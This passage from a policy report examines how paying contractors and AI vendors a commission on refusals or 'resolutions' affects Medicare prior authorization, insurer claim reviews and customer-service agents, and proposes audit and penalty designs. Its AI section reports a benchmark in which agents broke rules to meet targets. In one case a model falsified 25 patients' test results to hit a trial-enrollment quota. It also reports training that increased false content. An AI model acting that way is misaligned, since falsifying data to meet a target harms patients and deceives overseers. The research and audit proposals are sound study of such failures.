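CMS listed these treatments because it thinks doctors overuse them, which may explain a refusal rate above 50 per cent. For comparison, Medicare's regional contractors review requests for some other treatments and equipment, and CMS pays the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. The table gives their results from CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

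| Type of request | Requests refused | Decisions that an independent reviewer agreed with | Appealed claims overturned at the first level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient treatment | 20.8% | 99.5% | 18.4% |
| Regular non-emergency ambulance trips | 27.6% | 96.3% | 45.1% |
| Medical equipment | 27.1% | 100% | 38.4% |

Contractors paid no commission refused between a fifth and slightly more than a quarter of requests, while Virtix refused more than half. This is the strongest sign so far that WISeR may be refusing too many requests, but there are other possible explanations. Doctors new to a system leave out documents, and WISeR's figures cover only its first three months. The regional contractors' overall refusal rate was 28.8 per cent in 2023, when CMS added a group of spinal procedures to their list, and fell to 22.9 per cent the next year. A new list may therefore raise refusals,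 although those annual rates were well below half.

Refusal rates also depend on which treatments need approval. Private Medicare Advantage insurers refused only 7.7 per cent of requests in 2024, even though they keep the whole saving and so have a stronger financial reason to refuse. But they require approval for a far wider range of care. They handled about 170 requests per 100 members, compared with about 2 per 100 people in traditional Medicare, so many of their requests were probably routine. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that an insurer is careful, since 81 per cent of appeals against these insurers succeeded at least in part.

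Virtix is also only one of six companies, all on the same 25 per cent commission. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until it had finished its software. Virtix and Innovaccer started at opposite extremes on identical terms, which suggests that the commission alone does not determine how often companies refuse.

A fairer comparison would use treatments on both lists. Regional contractors review implanted spinal stimulators and cervical fusion, a type of neck surgery, in hospital outpatient departments across the country, and WISeR covers both. CMS chose the pilot states partly to compare them with other states served by the same regional contractor. It could have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of refusals from the pilot states and the comparison states, as in the trial that HMRC could run. If a much larger share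 of the company's refusals than the contractor's were wrong, WISeR would have a serious problem, whatever its overall refusal rate.

Even that result could not show that the commission was responsible, because CMS introduced the new companies, their AI tools and the commission together. To isolate the commission's effect, CMS would have to pay some of the companies for their costs instead, while keeping the software and coverage rules the same.

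The older programmes also show that prior authorization can save money without paying contractors a commission. The ambulance programme saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF. CMS's Federal Register notice creating WISeR (2025) cites the same programme as evidence that prior authorization did not harm patients, because emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise. This evidence supports checking requests in advance, but it comes from a programme whose contractors had nothing to gain from a refusal.

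### What the commission can explain

A company that cared only about commission would avoid these delays, because an undecided request earns it nothing and slow decisions lower its quality score. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything would also have earned no fees for as long as it lasted. The company said it had no alternative because CMS kept changing its requirements and would not postpone the launch. The pilot launched about six months after CMS announced it.

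Even an approved request could be delayed, because the doctor needs a tracking number from Medicare's claims system and the company has to obtain it through the regional contractor. One response to a March feedback form about Innovaccer described waits of more than a month and a half for a number. Paying the company a fixed fee would not have fixed the connection between the two computer systems.

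Payment by results may still have contributed to the delays through the companies' cash flow. They had to build portals, hire clinicians and process approvals before earning anything. CMS calculates each quarter's fees at least 120 days after the quarter ends, so it could not settle the first quarter's fees until the end of July. It may advance half the expected amount, without a quality adjustment, and deduct the advance from the final payment. A company short of money in February had a reason to hire fewer reviewers, as Concentrix did when its savings fell short. But none of the companies blames a lack of money in its published replies.

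The commission better explains doubtful refusals and unhelpful letters, because both can increase a company's income. Critics of the commission would expect Virtix's high refusal rate and incomplete letters. But unfinished software and inexperienced staff could produce the same pattern, and Zyter's failure to send any letters looks more like a breakdown than a strategy.

To tell whether a software fault or the commission is causing wrongful refusals, CMS could compare refusals of cheap and expensive treatments at the same company. A software fault should affect both about equally, unless the software handles them differently. If wrongful refusals were concentrated among the most expensive treatments, the commission would be the more likely cause.

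### Fewer treatments

By the summer, patients in the pilot states were receiving less of the care that WISeR covers. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 to compare the six states with the rest of the country. Patients there received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other treatments studied, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

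The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed, which suggests that the chaotic launch caused some of the early drop and that some patients were waiting for treatment rather than going without it. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, thought doctors might be adapting quickly and questioned whether the extra paperwork was worth what could be a small change in who gets care.

Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't separate care that a company refused from care that doctors never requested, for which companies earn nothing. If deterrence produces most of WISeR's savings, as Shi found it did with the recovery auditors, CMS could get much of them by requiring approval, even without paying commission on refusals.

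### The dispute in Congress

In May 2026 GAO ruled that CMS should have sent Congress its notice creating WISeR before the pilot began. Federal agencies must do this for any new rule that substantially affects the rights of people outside government. The health department, which oversees CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance, that the companies had volunteered, and that the coverage rules had not changed.

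GAO rejected these arguments in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The doctors had not volunteered, even if the companies had, and could choose only whether the review came before or after treatment. The regional contractors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they have to follow the company's decision. GAO reasoned that giving this power to companies with new technology and a share of the savings could change which claims Medicare pays, even under the same coverage rules. It did not find that the companies had wrongly refused anyone, and it called the pilot's eventual effects unclear.

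Democrats wrote to CMS in June asking for more information (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), but opposition to the pilot has not come only from Democrats. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. The same committee had passed an earlier attempt to cut off the pilot's funding in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law.

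The June bill stalled too, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

The outcome could affect many more patients than the pilot does now. A June 2025 CMS planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions in later years. Sutton told KFF Health News in June 2026 that CMS was not currently considering any changes to the list. Wrongly refusing a back injection usually leaves the patient in pain for more weeks, but delaying cancer treatment for as long as Washington's hospitals reported could do lasting harm.

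## Does human review hold up when reviewers are pressed for speed?

Purchasers often respond to concerns about a contractor's incentives by requiring a qualified person to approve every refusal, as CMS does in WISeR. The rule helps patients only if that person reads the evidence and sometimes overrules the software. Some of the evidence on what reviewers do comes from two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, which gain when they refuse a claim, much as a contractor paid a share of savings does. The rest comes from experiments in which people make decisions with advice from an AI system.

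### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. When a claim pairs a test or treatment with an illness that is not listed for it, the software marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records and found that, over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours. At six minutes each, the length of the check in the earlier benefits example, the same refusals would have taken 30,000 hours, or roughly 100 doctors working full time for those two months.

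Former employees said that Cigna's doctors never saw the patients' records and signed 50 refusals at a time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the PxDx system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that patients lost no care because they had already had the tests. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna later said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Cigna's own records document the pace, but the claim that doctors saw no files comes from former staff. Neither side has established how many of the refusals were wrong.

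Many of these refusals were worthwhile for Cigna because the reviews were short. A conventional refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A review that cost more than that would have cancelled the saving. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

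Cigna also set a pace for cases its doctors reviewed one at a time. In early 2022, its dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization request, according to a later ProPublica report. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action against Cigna over PxDx go ahead. He also held that none of the six plaintiffs had adequately alleged a wrongful denial of benefits, but he allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Cigna had produced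 nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class.

### UnitedHealth and the one per cent target

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages the care of patients who move from hospital to a nursing home. It initially offered insurers a deal in which everyone would share any savings. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need.

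Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers, who follow patients' progress. In 2022, the total days a manager's patients stayed were supposed to be within 3 per cent of the forecast. In 2023, the target became less than 1 per cent. Suppose a manager has 27 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days. Their combined stay can exceed the 459-day forecast by at most four days. If one patient catches pneumonia and needs another week, someone else has to leave early for the manager to meet the target.

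The documents show that the target existed, but its effect on staff is less certain. Former case managers said supervisors pressed them hard to meet it and turned down most requests for longer stays. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing it. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients, and that doctors made every decision to stop paying.

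Even if UnitedHealth is right about who made the decisions, the target applied to the people who prepared the cases. A purchaser that checked only how the signing doctor was paid would not have found it. The doctor may also rely on the forecast. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth doctor cited that figure when concluding that she had recovered enough to leave. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

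Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors. Their surviving claims are that UnitedHealth breached its duty of good faith and its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it had evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). Those records could show whether the target affected decisions, a question the judge left for later. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in September, when the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

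The 90 per cent error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict is an allegation about appeals, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of challenged refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so little can be inferred from the figure about refusals that were not challenged.

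### What makes people overrule an AI system

Experiments can separate the effects of time, effort and pay, which the insurance cases cannot. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. They had limited time for half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

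Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors were larger. The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts gave way to wrong advice in more than 7 per cent of the cases where they received it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The effect of a deadline seems to depend on when people see the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which hurried people were more likely to stick with whichever came first, the AI's recommendation or their own decision.

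More time can also make people reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were better at resisting wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. They may have taken longer on cases they found harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of different deadlines.

Making reviewers do more work to disagree has a clearer effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to correct each figure they marked as wrong, they became less engaged and accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Claims reviewers face a similar choice if they can agree with the AI in one click but have to write a justification to overrule it.

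Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from bonuses. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings neither significantly raised accuracy nor reduced over-reliance on the AI. But in an experiment with 853 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), putting money at stake made participants more likely to override the advice and improved their accuracy. Across that paper's experiments, people with AI advice were less willing to admit uncertainty than people without advice, even when money was at stake. This matters for claims, where holding back an uncertain case is a safeguard. All these payments rewarded accuracy, so the experiments do not show what happens when a reviewer's employer earns more from a refusal.

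Other studies give less reason to expect automatic deference. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction that contradicted other information when it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. They found no evidence of this in any of the experiments, including the last, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The result suggests that officials do not trust algorithms more than human experts, but they might still defer too much to both.

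People can also overrule an AI system too often. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants had reason to care how they looked to others. These participants knew the AI was 85 per cent accurate, but they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often than the others did, and their accuracy was lower (78.2 per cent compared with 80.9). When they replaced the AI's answer with their own, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

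### What the contract would have to require

A contract clause that requires only a doctor's signature would permit 1.2-second reviews. To set a minimum time, the purchaser could ask independent reviewers to work through a sample of cases without a deadline. If they average six minutes per case, a firm that proposes 10,000 refusals a month needs 1,000 hours of review, or about seven full-time reviewers. The purchaser can check that these reviewers are on the payroll, which is harder to fake than a record of how long a file stayed open. The minimum should apply to the average review time, not to each review, because some cases are simple.

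Reviewers also need the patient's full records, since HMRC's staff could do little for entitled parents without the payroll evidence. An AI-written explanation is a poor substitute. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not improve. The experiments on timing suggest that reviewers should record a provisional answer before they see the software's recommendation, which gives up some of the speed that the purchaser wanted from AI.

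Authority to overrule means the reviewer's decision takes effect without a manager's consent. Agreeing and disagreeing should require the same paperwork, and the reviewer should be able to hold a case open until missing evidence arrives.

The pay, targets and job security of reviewers, and of the people who prepare their cases, should not depend on what the reviewers decide. Paying reviewers a salary isn't enough if their dashboard limits them to four minutes per case. A contract also can't easily stop a firm on commission from promoting the reviewers who refuse the most. It would be safer for a different organisation to employ the reviewers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests.

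### Telling a good system from an inattentive reviewer

The overrule rate is the share of the software's proposed refusals that reviewers change. A low rate could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers seldom check its decisions. In this invented example, two firms have the same rate for opposite reasons.

| For every 1,000 proposed refusals | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals the software proposes | 20 | 180 |
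| Wrong refusals the reviewers catch | 18 | 18 |
| Overrule rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrongful refusals that take effect | 2 | 162 |

Planting known errors among the cases, as in the earlier test of officials who sign AI refusals, can reveal the difference between the firms. Out of 100 planted wrong refusals, firm A's reviewers would catch about 90 and firm B's about 10.

The results also give an estimate of how often the software is wrong:

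w = (O − f) ÷ (d − f)

Here w is the share of proposed refusals that are wrong, O is the overrule rate, d is the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct refusals that they overturn. If f is zero, w is 2 per cent for firm A (1.8 ÷ 90) and 18 per cent for firm B (1.8 ÷ 10). With only 100 test cases, firm B's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 17 per cent. That puts w between roughly 10 and 33 per cent, which is imprecise but still far above firm A's 2 per cent.

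The purchaser also has to seed some correct refusals, because a reviewer who overruled everything would catch every planted error. The purchaser can also use them to estimate f, the share of correct refusals that reviewers mistakenly overturn, which can greatly affect the estimate of w. If f is 1 per cent at firm B, the estimate of w falls from 18 to about 9 per cent.

The purchaser could make test cases by copying old cases in which the software was wrong, changing the names and dates, and attaching the original refusal. Copies are safer than altered live cases, because no patient suffers if the reviewer misses the error. The errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. A refusal that names the wrong part of the body is easy to spot, and a test made up of such cases would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The firm must not know which cases are tests, and there should be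 few enough of them that reviewers don't become unusually alert. At $30 a review, 100 planted errors and 100 correct refusals a month would cost $6,000 in reviewers' time.

The purchaser should publish the overrule rate and the catch rate together for each type of claim, but set no target for the overrule rate. Reviewers who need to look independent may overrule good recommendations, as the participants who worried about their image did. When the overrule rate falls, the software has probably improved if the catch rate holds steady, but the reviewers have probably stopped reading the files if the catch rate falls too.

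## What changes when an AI system does the work

Most of the evidence so far comes from contractors whose own staff prepared or made the decisions. A firm that uses an AI system still has managers and a budget, so it has the same reasons to skip a check as Concentrix or IBM had. But it can process another claim for pennies and adjust how strictly it screens millions of people by changing one number. The same technology can also record and repeat every decision, which human staff could not do.

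### Human checking becomes the main cost

In the earlier benefits example, staff spent 4 minutes deciding a claim and 6 more checking it, at $1 a minute. The check made up 60 per cent of the $10 cost. If software makes the first decision for 10 cents, the check makes up $6 of $6.10, or 98 per cent. A firm that drops the check now removes nearly all its costs.

A fee per case also gives the firm a stronger incentive to weaken checks when software does the work. A human decision-maker who skipped every check could still close only 15 cases an hour. Software has no such limit, so the firm's income depends on how fast its reviewers work and how many cases it lets skip review.

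The firm could instead spend its savings on safeguards. The $3.90 a case it saved on the first decision would pay for almost four more minutes of checking. Whether the firm spends the money this way depends largely on how the purchaser awards the contract. If the lowest price wins, as it did at Acea before the audits, a firm that spends the $3.90 on checking will lose to one that lowers its bid by that amount.

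### One setting for every case

EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews and decides on requests for scans, heart tests, cancer treatment and other specialised care for more than 100 insurers, including some Medicare and Medicaid contractors. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2024 that some insiders called its screening algorithm "the dial". The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval. It approves high-scoring requests immediately and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, though only a doctor can refuse a request.

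Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests for review. Raising the threshold from 75 to 95 per cent, for example, would send a request that scores 80 to a reviewer, who might refuse it, instead of approving it automatically. If the scores accurately predict the chance of approval, and requests between 75 and 95 average 85, reviewers will refuse about 15 of every 100 requests in that range. An insurer with 200,000 such requests a year would refuse about 30,000 more of them, even if its reviewers were no stricter than before.

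Some of those refusals would be correct, because a doctor may notice unnecessary treatment that the software missed. But here human review worked against the patient, since the alternative was automatic approval. A purchaser that only demanded more human review would have helped EviCore refuse more. The reviews were also short. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked there in 2018, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty.

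Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Under its more lucrative "risk contracts", EviCore takes on the cost of the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans, EviCore keeps whatever is left of that sum after paying for scans, or splits it with the insurer. When EviCore keeps all the savings, it gains $1,000 by refusing a $1,000 scan, compared with at most $250 at WISeR's rate.

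A flat rate would not remove the pressure. Former employees said that EviCore adjusted the algorithm when savings were too low to justify its contracts, and that clients did not know. The company could also approve more requests when doctors or employers complained to an insurer about refusals. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any standard, but he questioned whether a firm paid to reduce claims would judge them objectively.

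Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. It said the teams who develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. EviCore also said it interprets its medical guidelines the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, the threshold would still determine how many requests the reviewers saw.

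A purchaser would struggle to tell from refusal rates alone whether a threshold had been moved. EviCore's refusal rate for heart scans in Vermont's Medicaid programme ranged from 6.1 per cent in one three-month period to almost 15 per cent in another. A change in the algorithm or in the requests doctors sent could produce a swing like that. Vermont said it did not believe EviCore had made unfair recommendations.

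### When silence counts as success

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service often charge for each conversation the agent resolves, so they must define what counts as a resolution. Intercom charges $0.99 for each chat or email conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves, as Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's guide to its charges. A customer can confirm a resolution by typing something like "OK thanks". If the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom assumes the conversation was resolved and charges the same amount. It therefore also charges when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

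Intercom normally charges nothing when a customer asks for a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But a business can set Fin to collect information before handing the customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying before giving that information, Intercom treats the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

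In April 2026 HubSpot changed the price of its agent from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. It said the agent resolved 65 per cent of conversations, so the new price averages about 33 cents per conversation. That would pay for 20 seconds of a person's time at $1 a minute. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved if the agent shared a source or carried out an action, and the customer did not ask for a person or otherwise trigger a handover within 72 hours. Negative feedback after that does not change the result.

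Zendesk's 2024 terms were looser for some messages and let it count an automatic reply as a resolution if nobody answered it for 72 hours. One buyer with 14 support staff complained in the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that Zendesk had counted about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days against an allowance of 210, and that many of them were false. Zendesk has since stopped charging for some of these automatic replies.

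Under terms introduced in May 2026, Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. The conversation counts against the buyer's paid allowance only if the model classifies it as resolved. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar test. These rules are much better than counting a customer's silence as a resolution, but Zendesk's own model determines whether Zendesk has earned its fee. Zendesk's listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, prices each automated resolution at $1.50.

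Public bodies use these agents too. According to Zendesk, the tax collection office in San Bernardino County, California, used one to give "automated resolutions" to more than 3,000 enquiries, such as how to pay a bill, in the agent's first several weeks. The county may not pay on Zendesk's standard terms, but a count of resolutions would be a poor basis for payment unless someone also checked the answers.

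The risk would be greater in a benefits office. If the agent wrongly tells a claimant that it is too late to appeal, the claimant may type "OK thanks" and leave, which is a confirmed resolution under Intercom's definition. A language model that reads only the conversation may not detect the mistake either, because the claimant sounds satisfied.

### When the AI system gets the target

A firm can also pass its target on to the AI system by writing it into the instructions or by training the system on whatever earned money. Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared this formula to a contract. Developers intend it to give the right score in every situation, but it often doesn't, just as contracts usually leave some situations out.

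*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes a "complete contingent contract", one that covers every situation, as the ideal way to align an AI system with human goals. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) draws parallels between the reasons contracts fall short of this ideal and the reasons attempts to align AI do. People who draft contracts make mistakes, cannot enforce some terms and find it hard to think of everything. AI designers also make mistakes, cannot easily measure some of the things people value and face high engineering costs.

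Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. An employee whose boss wants 50 files closed a day knows that shredding the difficult ones does not count as closing them, even if no rule says so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI systems that could draw on law and custom in a similar way. A contract for AI-assisted decisions has gaps both in the purchaser's agreement with the vendor and in the objective the vendor gives its system. The purchaser may never see that objective.

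*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what AI agents do when a target conflicts with the rules. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, rules, a performance target and a computer with files it can edit. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but 25 of the 55 patients in the database narrowly miss the medical limit. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed without evidence that those 25 patients' test results were data entry errors and overwrote them all.

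Every scenario in the benchmark has two versions. One tells the agent that it must reach the target, and the other only mentions what depends on reaching it. Four AI models score each attempt for deliberate violations, excluding any score a model gives its own work. Li and colleagues first posted the benchmark in December 2025, and a later revision covers 12 models, most of them from 2026.

Violation rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their attempts. An explicit order made little difference overall, with agents breaking the rules in 34 per cent of attempts when given one and 29 per cent when not. The setting could matter far more. In two scenarios with nearly identical work, the models broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of attempts when preparing a journal article, but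 in only 4.5 per cent when applying to renew a research grant.

These rates do not predict how often a claims system would cheat, because Li and colleagues built loopholes into some scenarios and no person checked the AI judges' scores. Both versions also include a target, so the results cannot show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one. A third version without a target would measure that.

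In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a target applied through training. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Another AI model played 20 people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the preferred versions.

The trained models generally won more often, but harmful content also increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. False information in Qwen's posts increased the most, by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. In the one exception, false information in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, although the posts became more popular. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's product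 descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

A claims vendor could cause the same problem by accident. If it trained its system on refusal letters that nobody had challenged, the system could learn to write letters that leave people unsure how to challenge a decision. The training data would also include clear letters to people with weak cases, so the vendor might not notice the problem. El and Zou's experiment makes this plausible, but their models were small and wrote nothing like a refusal letter.

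### A different model behind the same service

A vendor paid a fixed price per case also gains by spending less on computing. It could switch to a cheaper model or limit the computing used on each file, while the letters and screens look the same. If the change saves 20 cents a case, the vendor gains $200,000 on a million cases. If it also causes one more wrongful refusal in every 200 cases, 5,000 people lose something they were entitled to. A vendor that charges by the token has the opposite incentive, because it earns more when its system uses more computing.

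The undisclosed changes that EviCore's former employees described were to a threshold, not a model. But they suggest that a client can miss a change that affects every request. Li and colleagues' results show why a change of model could matter as much. They ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same scenarios, including these four:

| Model family | Older version's violation rate | Newer version's violation rate |
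|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would explain. Still, a vendor that upgraded from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 in good faith could have made its system less careful. Cheaper models are not always worse. Qwen's smaller model broke the rules more often than its larger one (43.8 against 28.8 per cent), but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke them less often than the larger gpt-oss-120b (28.8 against 36.2 per cent). With about 80 attempts per model, chance could account for some of these gaps. A purchaser cannot judge a replacement model by its price or release date and has to test it.

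### What an AI system makes easier to check

Such tests are much easier with software than with people. HMRC kept no record of how long Concentrix's claimants waited, and a reviewer can't decide a 2015 claim again as if for the first time. An AI system can store the evidence it received for every case, along with its score, the threshold and the version of the model. If a vendor moved its threshold, a purchaser with those records could apply the old threshold to the stored scores and list everyone the change affected.

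Vendors already provide some of this to commercial buyers. Zendesk lets buyers trace their usage to individual customer requests and see why its software put a conversation in a particular payment tier. Since May 2026, it has also listed the requests it counted as resolved. A buyer who doubts a charge can therefore look up the case behind it, whereas HMRC had to have staff reopen the files to check Concentrix's decisions.

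A purchaser could also copy Li and colleagues' method and run two versions of a system on the same past claims. If the versions disagreed on 200 of 10,000 claims, doctors would need to read only those 200 to see whether the change had done harm. At $30 per claim, the review would cost $6,000 instead of $300,000. The comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make. It also works only if the vendor keeps the old version and limits random variation, since some AI systems can give different answers to the same question.

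Software can be shielded from the commission in a way that staff cannot. Staff at a firm paid on commission generally know that their wages depend on refusals. An AI system needs no information about the fee, and the purchaser can read its instructions to make sure they contain none. The purchaser could also test the system with pairs of medical requests that differ only in the price of the treatment, which a human reviewer would probably notice. If the system refuses the expensive version more often, the price is affecting a decision that should depend on medical need.

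Second opinions also become easier to get. A model that breaks a rule while pursuing a target can often recognise the violation when its only task is to judge. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own attempts afterwards, the models identified 247 of their 298 violations (83 per cent) as unethical.

Suppose a firm refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A second model reads all 1,000 files for 10 cents each and flags 80 of the wrong refusals and 90 of the correct ones. A doctor then reads the 170 flagged files at $30 each. This costs $5,200 and misses 20 errors, assuming the doctor catches every error in the flagged files. Having doctors read every file would cost $30,000, and they would miss 90 errors if they were as inattentive as firm B's reviewers in the earlier example.

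The second model will catch fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, such as misreading the same blurred scan. In Li and colleagues' study, pairs of AI judges agreed on whether an attempt was a violation 86.5 to 95.1 per cent of the time, but they may have agreed because they shared a blind spot. The vendor should not run the second model if its fee depends on the answer, as Concentrix's did when it reconsidered its own decisions.

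Records also contain only what reached the system. If HMRC had automated its child benefit checks without the payroll data, rerunning the 23,794 cases would have repeated the same mistakes. People who never make a request leave no record. In Vermont, requests for heart scans fell by 38 per cent in little more than a year under EviCore. The company calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests, while doctors say firms like EviCore also discourage legitimate requests. To find out who is right, a purchaser would have to examine the medical records of patients whose doctors never requested a scan.

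## How an AI contract could price in safety

Stored records and repeat tests help a purchaser find more of a contractor's mistakes, but the contractor will change its behaviour only if being caught costs it more than it earns from the mistakes. The penalty needed depends mainly on the fee for a refusal and the chance that someone finds a wrongful refusal.

### The penalty that removes the gain

Call the fee f, and call q the probability that someone finds a wrongful refusal and reverses it. With clawback alone, each wrongful refusal is worth (1 − q) × f to the contractor on average. If the contractor also pays a penalty P each time it is caught, it stops gaining only when:

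P ≥ f × (1 − q) ÷ q

In an illustrative case, a firm that receives 15 per cent of savings earns $750 by refusing a $5,000 treatment. Patients challenge 10 per cent of wrongful refusals and win 80 per cent of those challenges, so q, the proportion of wrongful refusals overturned, is 0.08. For every 100 wrongful refusals, the firm returns 8 fees and keeps 92, worth $69,000. To cancel that gain, the penalty for each of the 8 overturned refusals would have to be $8,625, more than eleven times the fee.

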